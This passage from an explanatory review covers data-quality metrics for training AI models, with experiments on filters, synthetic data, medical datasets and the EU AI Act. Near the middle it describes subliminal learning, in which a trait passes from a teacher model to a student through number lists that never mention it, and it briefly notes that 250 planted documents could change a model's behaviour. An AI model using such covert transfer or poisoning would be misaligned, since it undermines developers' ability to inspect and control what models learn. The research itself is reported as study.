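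Clipped Density passed 19 of the 30 tests, compared with 17 for Density in the same rerun, and Clipped Coverage passed 14, compared with 13 for Coverage. Salvy and colleagues dispute a few of the failures, including two in which Clipped Coverage scored 0.947 and 0.941 and the minimum was 0.95. Clipped Coverage would still fail at least 12 tests if all the disputed ones counted as passes.

The main improvement is that the scores are easier to interpret. Salvy and colleagues calibrated both metrics so that replacing a tenth of a good dataset with noise lowers the score by about 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the best generators scored about 0.4, the same as a mixture of 40% real images and 60% noise. A score of 0.4 does not necessarily mean that 60% of the generated images are noise, so a user still has to work out what is wrong with them.

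*CADMA* (2026) prevents one synthetic item from covering many real ones by pairing each synthetic item with at most one real item whose ball contains it. If the synthetic data in the example were 1.5 and four copies of 300, Coverage would be 80%, but the new score would be 20%. Five copies of 1.5 would still score 80%, because there are enough copies to match 0, 1, 2 and 3 separately.

The paper's tests use artificial clusters and CIFAR-10 images. They move synthetic items from some groups into another or replace them with outliers. The average error was 0.027 for the new score, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.209 for Coverage. For images, the new score and Clipped Coverage both rely on DINOv2 embeddings, and neither needs labels.

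### Predicting how useful the data will be

A developer may care less about how closely a dataset resembles a reference than about how well a model trained on it will work. In *SDQM*, Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues (2025) try to predict this for object detection, in which a model draws boxes around things such as aircraft. They combine measures of brightness, box shape, object position and embedding similarity, among others. They use a random forest, a regression method, to learn how to weight these measures to predict a detector's mAP50, a standard accuracy score. A box counts as correct for this score if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

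The main reported correlation between the metric and mAP50 is 0.87, compared with 0.59 for β-recall and 0.45 for α-precision. But when Zenith and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten different splits of their results, the average was 0.78. The average rank correlation, which matters more to someone choosing between datasets, was only 0.58. The comparison with other metrics is also uneven, because the random forest was trained on mAP50 scores and the other metrics were not.

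All these results come from one detector, YOLOv11n, trained for ten epochs (passes through the data). The metric itself also depends on that detector, because one of its most important components requires training YOLOv11n on the synthetic data for ten epochs and testing it on real images. The metric therefore saves time only if the developer plans a longer training run, and it requires labels for both datasets.

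The hundreds of data points are all subsets of three collections, so they are less varied than they look. Zenith and colleagues shuffled the subsets before splitting them, so subsets of the same collection could be used both to fit the formula and to test it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the formula would work for a fourth collection or another detector.

Their appendix also shows how much the choice of reference matters. MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1, was between 0.61 and 0.90 when comparing the training and validation parts of the real images in RarePlanes, a collection of aerial pictures. The same comparison gave only about 0.01 for WASABI, a collection of frames from 519 videos. Someone using one part of WASABI as the reference would therefore conclude that the other part was hardly realistic.

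### The cost of turning one dataset into another

Optimal transport measures the least work needed to turn one dataset into another. Let *c*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) be the cost of moving an item from *x*ᵢ to *y*ⱼ, and *π*ᵢⱼ the share of the data that makes this move. The transport distance, also called the Wasserstein distance when the cost is a distance between items, is

$$W = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, c(x_i, y_j)$$

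where the moves must use up the whole of the first dataset and produce the whole of the second.

Suppose half of the values in one dataset are 0 and half are 10, while in another three quarters are 0 and a quarter are 10. Turning one into the other requires moving at least a quarter of the data by 10, so the distance is 2.5. If the values were 0 and 1,000, it would be 250. The total variation distance is 0.25 in both cases, because it ignores how far apart the values are.

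Comparing labelled datasets by optimal transport also requires a distance between labels. In 2020, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proposed using the transport distance between the items that carry each label, which allows comparison of datasets with different label sets. *LAVA*, the valuation method that doesn't depend on the buyer's learning algorithm, also uses optimal transport but still needs a trustworthy validation set.

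For text and images, the distances between individual examples usually come from an embedding model. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) uses optimal transport to measure realism and diversity separately for text, and reports that modern embeddings are good enough to detect differences that people can interpret. Achterberg and colleagues note that the optimal transport distance between datasets is particularly sensitive to missing or spurious clusters in synthetic data, but can be slow to compute for large datasets.

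### Simulated and real roads

Developers of driving systems use simulators to create rare or dangerous situations. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews measures that compare simulation with reality in how the sensor data looks, how the vehicle moves, and how well its perception works.

*A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares the visual style of two datasets, because simulated scenes rarely have matching real photographs. A simulator could match the style of real images but still show too few cyclists. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the Fréchet distance to compare a vehicle's path in each test setting with its path in the real world. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path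 while a dog walks the other, without either turning back.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) compares perception on matched real and simulated scenes. The real frames come from KITTI, a driving dataset, and their counterparts come from Virtual KITTI 2, which reproduces the same camera movements in a simulator. Three trained systems run on both sets to predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. The results apply to those systems, and another system might react to different flaws in the simulation.

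Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation*, train a new detector on each dataset instead. They used the original Virtual KITTI, KITTI itself and BDD100K, another real driving dataset. They kept only the vehicle labels, because the method requires labels that all the datasets share, and trained a YOLOv5s detector on 7,400 images from each. The table gives the average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1:

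| Training data | Tested on Virtual KITTI | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI (simulated) | 0.936 | 0.618 | 0.365 |
| KITTI (real) | 0.759 | 0.985 | 0.256 |
| BDD100K (real) | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.712 |

Virtual KITTI's realism score of 0.49 is a weighted average of two ratios, 0.66 for KITTI and 0.39 for BDD100K. Each ratio is the score of a detector trained on Virtual KITTI when tested on the real dataset, divided by its score on Virtual KITTI itself. The weights are questionable because BDD100K counts for more than KITTI, although Virtual KITTI is a copy of KITTI. Each weight depends on how well a detector trained on that real dataset does on the simulated images relative to its own test images. BDD100K's test images are hard, so its detector scores low on them, which raises the weight.

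The table also shows that much of the gap has little to do with simulation. On BDD100K, the detector trained on simulated images did better than the one trained on real KITTI images (0.365 against 0.256). On KITTI, the simulation-trained detector did almost as well as the one trained on real BDD100K images (0.618 against 0.642). Two real datasets can differ from each other as much as a simulated dataset differs from either, so a low score against one reference is weak evidence that the simulation is unrealistic.

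## Training experiments: whether a quality score predicts what a model learns

Developers want quality scores for data mainly because they hope the scores will predict how well a model performs after training. Researchers can test this by training models on high-scoring and low-scoring data and comparing the results. According to *Data Optimization for LLMs*, nearly all earlier studies used "data quality" to mean correctness or cleanness. In these training experiments, it means how well the trained model performs, so a dataset can count as high quality without being faithful to reality.

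Xie, in *What is data quality?*, an essay about language models, argues for this meaning. Xie assigns quality to the process that generates the data, such as a web crawl followed by a particular filter. A process has high quality if models trained on the datasets it produces do well on the tasks of interest. If *P* is the process and *D* is a dataset it produces, then

$$Q(P) = E_{D \sim P}\left[\text{task score of a model trained on } D\right]$$

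where E is the average over the datasets that the process could produce. The definition holds the tasks, the model, the training method and the computing budget fixed, and changing any of these can change the result.

In Xie's example of why scoring items individually fails, the web contains a million copies of its highest-scoring document. A developer who selects the million highest-scoring documents gets the same text a million times. Removing duplicates solves this case, but an item's score still can't reflect what else is in the dataset. A model learns less from the ten-thousandth banana bread recipe than from the first, even if both are equally well written.

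Scoring a whole dataset by training a model on it avoids this problem, but Xie considers it too specific. Two random samples from the same source produce slightly different models, and a developer can't control this random variation. A score for one sample also doesn't show how well a model trained on a larger sample from the same source would perform, although results usually improve predictably with the amount of data.

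To make the measure less dependent on one model or task, Xie suggests averaging it over the models, training methods and tasks that people use. The result then depends on how many people use each. Suppose dataset A raises a small model's score by 4 points and lowers a large model's by 1, while dataset B raises both by 1. If 80% of developers train the small model and the rest train the large one, A's average benefit is 3 points and B's is 1. If only 20% train the small model, A's average falls to zero and B is the better dataset.

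A developer who adjusts the data until the test scores improve also leaks information about the test into the training data. Xie thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, because what ultimately matters is how well the model works for its users, and recommends checking the result on benchmarks that weren't used to choose the data. But users can be wrong in the same way as the data, as park managers would be if they judged a poaching model by the rangers' entries.

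### Four scores for single examples

Scores for single items could still be useful guides, even if they can't define quality. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested four of them. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to follow instructions, using pairs of prompts and responses. The four scores were:

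- the length of the example in tokens
- the response ratio, which is the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt
- the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response
- "semantic density", which is higher when the response uses rarer words

For each score, they sorted the examples, split them into low, middle and high bins with about the same number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin. With two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two collections of instructions (Natural Instructions and FLAN), this took 48 training runs. They measured each model's perplexity on held-out examples and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate its answers to 100 held-out prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

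The response ratio was the most reliable guide. Its high bin gave clearly lower (better) perplexity than the others, and that bin's ratings were towards the upper end for every combination of model and collection. Similarity also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN its middle bin gave the best results.

Necula and colleagues traced this reversal to an overlap between the scores. In Natural Instructions, 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios were also in the high bin for similarity. In FLAN, 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios were in the middle bin and only 20% in the high one. When the researchers removed these high-ratio examples from FLAN and re-sorted the rest by similarity, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the most similar examples instead hardly changed the results for the response ratio. At least part of similarity's success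 on Natural Instructions therefore came from its correlation with the response ratio.

The response ratio may owe its own success to something simple:

| Collection and response-ratio bin | Median prompt, tokens | Median response, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions, high | 134.5 | 9 |
| Natural Instructions, low and middle | 162.5 | 1 |
| FLAN, high | 44 | 24.5 |
| FLAN, low and middle | 113.5 | 3 |

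In this kind of training, the model learns mainly from predicting the response, and the prompt only provides context. Judging by the medians, responses make up around a third of the tokens in FLAN's high bin and about 3% in the others. A model trained on the high bin therefore gets perhaps ten times as many response tokens to learn from for the same total number of tokens. The ratio is a good guide to training efficiency, but it is closer to a measure of quantity than of quality.

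The ratio does not measure fidelity. One high-ratio example in FLAN asks for a positive review of a business and gives a full review as the answer. A low-ratio example gives a long review and asks whether it is positive. Moving the same review from the question to the answer changes the ratio greatly, but the pair represents customers' opinions just as well.

The 48 runs also provide narrow evidence, because they all used the same random seed and a tenth of the training data, and covered only the early part of instruction tuning. The uncertainty ranges for the ratings overlapped heavily, so the conclusion depends mostly on perplexity. Necula and colleagues advise against using any one score as a universal filter, because a filter based on response ratio would discard short answers that are correct and useful.

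### Scores for whole datasets

*DataPrep-Bench* tested 18 metrics on whole datasets and found that existing metrics work in some domains and fail in others. For each domain, it collected 8 to 14 public datasets, trained three base models on each, and correlated each metric's scores with the trained models' results.

Their own metric, the Distributional Alignment Score, compares a dataset with a reference dataset for the domain. It starts with a similarity *k* between two embeddings *a* and *b*, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart:

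$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b \rVert^2}{2}\right)$$

If *x* and *x*′ are random items from the dataset, and *y* and *y*′ are random items from the reference, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is given by

$$MMD^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

The score is −MMD, so the best possible value is zero. Suppose all the items in the dataset have the same embedding, all the items in the reference share a different one, and the two embeddings are a distance of 1 apart. The average similarity is 1 within each dataset and 0.61 between them. MMD² is then 2 − 1.21 = 0.79, and the score is −0.89.

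The score had the highest average correlation with downstream performance, or tied for it, in four of the six domains:

| Domain | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Science | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Medicine | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

In finance, the average correlation was only 0.18 in size, and Qwen's had the opposite sign to Llama's and Mistral's. Other metrics also changed direction between models. In law, the correlation for Deita-Quality, a model that rates single examples, was 0.59 in size with Llama, and 0.46 and 0.24 in the opposite direction with Qwen and Mistral. A developer who relied on this metric would have chosen better data for one model and worse data for another, without knowing which was which.

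The strong results are less certain than they look because they come from so few datasets. With eight datasets, as in medicine, an observed correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.95. The task may also have been easy. In the mathematics group, three of the ten datasets were about mathematics and seven were general, so a metric could do well just by separating mathematics from everything else, which wouldn't help a buyer choose among three mathematics datasets.

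*DataPrep-Bench* partly attributes the score's poor results in finance and law to having only one dataset out of eight on each subject, but the score did well in medicine with the same mix. It also suggests that general-purpose embeddings don't represent professional conventions well, which is plausible but untested.

The score also inherits any faults in its reference. The reference for medicine is ReasonMed, whose 370,000 examples were generated by AI agents and may not resemble medical practice.

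### Human ratings as a guide to filtering

If automatic scores are unreliable, one alternative is to ask people which documents are good. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DataComp-LM* as part of a large set of experiments on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. At each model size, they kept the model and training method fixed and changed only the data, so differences in results came from the data.

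Sixteen graduate students and professors in AI rated 499 random web documents as good or bad for training a language model. The instructions linked to a list of the tasks the researchers would test the models on. Three people rated each document, and pairs of raters agreed 71% of the time on average. In the accompanying examples, a noodle recipe and a generic article on the pros and cons of buying a travel guide counted as good, while a page promoting a radio show about 1980s rock counted as bad.

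Li and colleagues then checked whether the automatic filters that agreed best with these ratings also produced the best models. They measured agreement by AUC, here the chance that a filter ranks a good document above a bad one. They scored each model by its average on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A filter that asks a language model whether each document is useful had the highest agreement, with an AUC of about 0.82, but the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5. Several simple word-based classifiers produced models that scored above 31. Of these classifiers, the ones that produced the best and worst models both had AUCs of about 0.73.

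The raters had been asked about usefulness for training, so they were answering the right question. Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people may choose documents that are individually good but too alike, which is the problem Xie describes. The comparison also covers a limited number of filters, all of which selected from text that had already passed basic checks for spam and duplicates. Human ratings might be more useful for separating prose from gibberish than for ranking readable pages.

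The examples used to train a classifier mattered much more. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to recognise different sorts of "good" text, and each time kept the tenth of the web documents that most resembled it:

| Examples of good text | Average score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
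| A mixture of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages | 37.5 |
| Popular web pages | 34.7 |

Wikipedia is more carefully written than Reddit, but in many of the tests a model has to answer questions, and the instructions and forum posts contain questions with answers. The result fits Xie's view that quality depends on the tasks, but it doesn't show that forum posts are more accurate than an encyclopedia.

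### A good filter can become a bad one

Filtering also involves a trade-off between data quality and quantity. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that learn to match images to captions. They started with 128 million image–caption pairs from the web. A popular filter, which uses another model to score how well each caption fits its image, keeps about 10% of them.

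After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data had an average accuracy on 18 tasks 7.5 percentage points higher than the model trained on unfiltered data. The advantage shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million pairs the model trained on unfiltered data did better.

The reason is repetition. By 450 million, a model trained on the filtered pairs has seen each one about 35 times, while a model trained on everything has seen each pair three or four times. Goyal and colleagues assume that the usefulness of a pair decays exponentially each time the model sees it again. If *b* is its initial usefulness and *τ* is the number of repetitions that halves it, its usefulness after *k* repetitions is

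$$b_k = b \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Suppose filtered pairs start out twice as useful as ordinary ones, and usefulness halves every ten repetitions. After 34 repetitions, a filtered pair's usefulness has fallen from 2 to 0.19, while an ordinary pair the model has seen four times still has a usefulness of 0.81.

The same reversal appeared when Goyal and colleagues varied how strict a filter was. After training on 32 million pairs, keeping the top 10 to 20% gave the best results and keeping 40% gave the worst. After 640 million, the order was reversed. They caution that the reversal may come later for larger collections, because their models learn by comparing pairs with one another, and a larger collection offers many more comparisons.

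Fan, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, found a similar pattern for language models. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on several versions of FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection of web text. Models trained on the versions filtered for quality did well early on but improved less and less as training continued. On a more repetitive collection, a model trained on the top fifth by quality ended up worse than one trained on the whole collection.

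Selecting for diversity alone, by leaving out documents with similar embeddings, gave worse results than using unfiltered FineWeb, apparently because it removed too many good documents. Fan and colleagues got their best results by optimising quality and diversity together. Their selection beat unfiltered FineWeb by 2.6% on average, but beat the best existing filter by only 0.7%.

A quality score that leaves out the length of training can therefore be wrong about a dataset even when it ranks individual items sensibly. The filtered pairs were better for a model that trained on each pair once.

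### Data that helps one model and harms another

The effect of a dataset also depends on what the model can already do. *DataPrep-Bench* includes an experiment in which twelve automated methods turned the same finance books into questions and answers. The researchers trained two base models on the results, together with a general set of instructions, and compared them with models trained on the general instructions alone. The table gives the average score on three finance tests for some of the methods:

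| Finance data added | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 15.1 |
| Questions written by Claude Opus 4.6 from a single prompt | 44.4 | 28.4 |
| Questions written by GPT-5.2 from a single prompt | 48.1 | 27.4 |
| DataFlow-Skill, a multi-step pipeline | 64.8 | 36.5 |

All twelve methods improved Llama's score, but ten of them lowered Qwen's. Llama started from a very low score, so it may have improved just from training on examples of how to answer finance questions. Qwen may already have been able to answer them and picked up the data's faults. Whatever the reason, a single score for the Claude data's usefulness would be wrong for at least one of the two models.

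A more surprising example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, experimenters instruct a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then produces unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, that never mentions the trait. A student model trained on these lists sometimes acquires the obsession, to the point of answering other questions with cat puns.

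Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared the same base model, but generally not when the base models differed. The same file could therefore be harmless for one student and not for another, and an inspector who read every number in it would find nothing about cats. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that needs fewer computing resources because it adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, the effect of the data depends on the training method as well as on the model.

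### Effects that do not add up

Many scores for whole datasets are averages of scores for single items, which makes sense only if each item contributes a fixed amount. Li and colleagues' experiments show that the same sources can help or hurt depending on the text they replace. They replaced a third of each of four collections of web text with sources that developers usually consider high quality, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This raised the trained model's average test score by 2.2 points for the weakest collection, C4, and by 1.7 and 1.4 points for two others. It lowered the score by 1.2 points for their own filtered collection, which was the best of the four.

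The effects of small additions can be even less predictable. In the poisoning experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to change a model's behaviour but 100 were not, so the effect wasn't proportional to the number of documents. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some examples with little or no effect on their own can change a model's behaviour once ordinary examples of the same kind are mixed in.

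Intuition about single items also fails for duplicates. Li and colleagues' final collection still contained so many near-copies that a standard tool for removing them would have deleted 85% of its documents, yet models trained on it did very well. The researchers suggest that only very large amounts of repetition do harm, or that removing near-copies too aggressively also removes many good documents. Neither suggestion has been tested directly, but the result is a reason not to treat low redundancy as good in itself.

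### How often rankings transfer

Defenders of general quality scores can reasonably reply that a buyer only needs the better of two datasets for one model to usually be the better one for others, even if the effects aren't exactly the same. Xie notes that most people assume the ranking carries over in this way.

The best evidence for the assumption comes from Li and colleagues. They compared ten ways of selecting data, and trained models of four sizes on each selection. They then calculated how well the results for the smaller models predicted those for the largest, which had 6.9 billion parameters:

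| Size of the smaller model | Correlation with the results at 6.9 billion | Computing time for one training run |
|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 0.838 | 26 hours |
| 1.4 billion | 0.956 | 240 hours |
| 2.8 billion | 0.982 | 740 hours |

The times are for a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. The largest model needed 3,700 hours, and the smallest gave a useful forecast in less than 1% of that time. Further experiments suggested that the gains from better data depended little on training settings. These correlations are higher than almost any that *DataPrep-Bench* reports for metrics that require no training.

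However, Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally larger pools of text to select from, with about 57 tokens for every training token at each size, so a strict filter was no more likely to run short of text for a large model than for a small one. The experiment therefore did not test the problem that Goyal and colleagues found. When they kept the pool the same and trained for longer, the ranking reversed. The two results are compatible, and a developer with a limited supply of data should expect the reversal.

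The models in Li and colleagues' comparison also had the same basic design and were evaluated on the same mostly English tests. *DataDecide* (2025) compared results on individual tests for models trained on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and ARC, a set of school science questions, small models could be used to predict, with little compute, which collections would be best for the largest model. For SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, the best collection was hard to predict at every size.

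Rankings transferred less well between models in further training on narrow subjects. Results for the response ratio were consistent across Necula and colleagues' two models, but in the finance experiment most of the added datasets improved Llama's performance and reduced Qwen's.

On balance, the reply is right about broad collections of web text for similar models, as long as there is enough text to avoid heavy repetition. It supports small trial runs much more than it supports training-free scores. A trial run measures data using a model and a set of tasks, so it can forecast the data's usefulness for similar models without having to predict it for every model and task.

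### Whose writing a quality filter keeps

A filter can improve every model's test scores and still make a dataset less faithful to its target population. Gururangan, Card and colleagues examined this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), using the case of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had filtered web text with a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web pages from random web pages. Gururangan and colleagues built a replica of the classifier from its published description and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers, which they could match to information about each school's area.

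Across 968 schools, articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools or from places with more expensive homes, more college graduates and fewer rural residents. Each difference was modest after accounting for the others. For example, the average score was one percentage point higher where the median home value was twice as high. These factors tend to occur together, so the gap between a wealthy city and a poor rural area was larger than any one of these differences. All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

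Small differences in scores can still change who is in the dataset. According to the analysis, articles from an entirely rural county would score about 7 points lower than those from an entirely urban county, other things being equal. Suppose half of all articles are rural, urban articles score 20% on average and rural ones 13%, and the filter keeps each article with a probability equal to its score. Only 39% of the articles it keeps would be rural (13 out of 33). In terms of Meng's identity, the filter correlates being in the dataset with where the writer lives, which affects any question whose answer differs between city and country.

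The filter didn't make the data more factually accurate in exchange. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Subject and style affected scores far more. Among school opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered a score by about 5 points. Among essays from an English-language exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than amateur fan fiction.

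The study's newspapers all used the same website template, so they aren't a random sample of American student writing. The researchers also tested only a replica of one filter from 2020. Later filters use other examples of good text and probably favour other writers. But any classifier trained to recognise a chosen kind of text will keep more text by people who write that way, whether the examples come from an encyclopedia or a forum that explains things simply.

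Gururangan and colleagues accept that some filtering is unavoidable, since much of the web is spam and page code, and that a developer may have good reasons to prefer formal prose. They recommend that developers state why they chose their criteria and examine what the filter discarded as well as what it kept. Higher test scores can't replace that check unless the tests include the kinds of writing that the filter removed.

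## Metric catalogues, standards and law: what is done without a single score

Developers of medical software have to decide whether a dataset is good enough, and no single score will decide it for them. One alternative is a checklist that splits data quality into many properties and measures each one separately. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, drew up such a list from a literature review. They identified 5,408 studies, kept 120, and found 461 different terms for aspects of data quality, often with no definition. They grouped these by meaning into 15 dimensions. Becker and colleagues, a larger team that includes all five of the original researchers, reorganised the list in 2026 into 26 dimensions, mainly by promoting subdimensions. The dimensions form five clusters, and the team considers 14 of them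 mostly measurable:

| Cluster | What it covers | Measurable dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Errors by devices and people | Accuracy, noisy labels, completeness |
| Timeliness | Whether the data are up to date | Currency |
| Representativeness | The match with the intended patients | Class balance, granularity, dataset size, variety |
| Informativeness | How clearly and usefully the data convey information | Feature importance, informative missingness, uniqueness |
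| Consistency | Uniform format and stable distributions | Distribution drift, homogeneity, syntactic consistency |

The other 12 need mostly human judgement. An example is whether a trained physician or a second-semester student made the diagnoses.

METRIC is for judging a dataset against a known use. Less noise, for instance, is not always better, because a model trained only on clean recordings may fail in a clinic where recordings are noisy. The noise in a model's training data should therefore resemble the noise in the recordings it will be used on.

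"Completeness" here refers only to empty fields, not missing patients, so the rangers' records in the made-up park would be 100% complete. The 2024 version also included coverage, with the example of a dataset in which all the 20- to 40-year-olds are healthy, although people of that age do get the disease. Coverage is not among the 14 measurable dimensions.

### Choosing a metric by decision tree

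Metric Hub assigns 60 metrics to those 14 dimensions. Twenty researchers from several fields collected them over four rounds, in which small groups proposed metrics and then reviewed one another's lists. The metrics therefore rest on expert agreement, not on tests of whether they predict anything. Each metric has a card with its definition, range, uses and pitfalls. Common pitfalls include sensitivity to outliers and dependence on settings the user must choose.

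Many of the metrics require something that not every dataset has, such as repeated measurements or a second annotator. Becker and colleagues therefore provide a decision tree for each dimension. The tree for accuracy starts with whether a ground truth exists, meaning repeated measurements or a trusted reference. If it does, the developer can measure how well the data agree with it. One option is the Bland–Altman coefficient of repeatability. Two measurements of the same thing should differ by no more than this coefficient about 95% of the time.

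If there is no ground truth, the developer checks whether anyone has measured a blank sample, which contains none of the substance of interest. This gives the limit of detection, the smallest amount the method can distinguish from nothing, and the limit of quantification, the smallest amount it can measure reliably.

Without a blank sample either, the tree leads to entropy, as a stand-in for noise. Becker and colleagues expect this to be a common outcome, and Schwabe and colleagues had already written that a ground truth for medical data is usually unattainable. For heart recordings, the team used a version called sample entropy. Let *B* be the number of pairs of short stretches of the signal that closely match, and *A* the number of those pairs that still match when each stretch is one reading longer. Then

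$$\text{SampEn} = -\ln\frac{A}{B}$$

A value of 0.10 means that about 90% of the matching pairs continue to match. Entropy measures how regular a signal is, not whether it is correct. If a faulty device added the same amount to every reading, the entropy would not change. By this measure, a flat line from a disconnected electrode would look perfectly clean, and an accurate recording of an irregular heartbeat would look noisy. Becker and colleagues concede that entropy is not an accuracy metric in the classical sense, but they prefer a rough indication to none.

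### Disturbing a dataset of heart recordings

They tried the method on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second electrocardiograms from 18,885 patients. The intended task was to predict a patient's diagnosis from the recording. The decision trees led to 16 metrics, which the team calculated for the whole collection and for three deliberately distorted subsets:

- 4,000 recordings of men and 1,000 of women
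- 4,048 recordings from a single type of device, the CS-12
- 250 recordings of healthy patients and 4,750 of patients with other diagnoses

| Metric | Whole collection | Few women | One device | Few healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of devices (Hill number) | 5.59 | 5.13 | **1.00** | 5.04 |
| Balance of the sexes (Hill number) | 2.00 | **1.47** | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Imbalance ratio, diagnoses | 3.59 | 3.24 | 4.41 | **8.77** |
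| Mean entropy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Mean age | 62.8 | 60.8 | 70.9 | 69.7 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, sex | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The figures in bold measure the property that the team disturbed. Four other metrics hardly changed. In every version, the recordings were 100% complete, the background information was 36 to 37% complete, the currency score was 0.36 or 0.37, and there were no duplicates.

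Becker and colleagues take the changes as confirmation that the approach detects meaningful differences. But the bold figures had to change. The Hill number here is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so any dataset that is 80% male and 20% female scores 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or 1.47. The experiment shows that the calculations work, but it doesn't show that the numbers indicate anything about quality.

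Entropy rose in the single-device subset, but Becker and colleagues had picked that device because its recordings had the highest average entropy of any common device. The patients in this subset were also about eight years older on average and had a different mix of diagnoses. The team accepts that the patients, rather than the device, might explain the extra entropy.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with their statement that unrelated metrics stayed largely the same. The maximum mean discrepancy between men's and women's data rose from 0.17 to 0.22 when the team removed most of the women, but to 0.33 when they removed most of the healthy patients and left the sexes balanced. Someone using it to check sex balance would have blamed the wrong subset. It measures how different the two groups are, not how many people are in each, and that difference can depend on their illnesses.

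The catalogue did reveal that ages in the collection span 298 years, because its creators had recorded everyone over 99 as 300 to protect their privacy. A developer who missed this would train a model on impossible ages, and the substitution also makes the mean ages in the table too high. But most recordings had only one annotator, so none of the metrics for noisy labels applied, and the team has no figure for how many diagnoses are wrong.

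Becker and colleagues have no thresholds for a good or bad result, and think that fixed thresholds for all uses are unlikely to exist. They did not train a model on the subsets, so the study provides no evidence that a better value on any metric leads to better predictions or better care. They recommend the metrics mainly for comparing versions of the same dataset. A combined grade, like the ones on food packaging, would first require an understanding of how the dimensions affect one another.

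The case study also doesn't compare its data with an outside population. A Hill number of 2.00 means equal numbers of men and women. The team calls this a perfect distribution, but whether it is the right one depends on who will use the product.

*From Big Data to Fast Data* applies similar reasoning to data from cars. It treats individual characteristics of a dataset as measurable, but not the quality of the whole, and narrows a list of more than 38 characteristics to relevance, balance, diversity and similarity. It leaves out accuracy because choosing which moments a car records does not make its sensors more accurate. That is sensible for planning data collection, but someone approving the finished dataset would need to include accuracy.

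### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data behind high-risk systems, such as those that help diagnose patients or select job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10* page has the text as amended in July 2026. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of its use. A developer can meet these conditions with a combination of datasets.

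The article contains no number, metric or test of what counts as sufficient. A single legal limit would be hard to write, partly because the same measured defect can do very different amounts of harm. Under a legal maximum for the data defect correlation, for example, the Indian version of the Facebook vaccine survey could have passed and the American version failed, even though the American version had the smaller error.

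The 2026 amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

### What the standards measure

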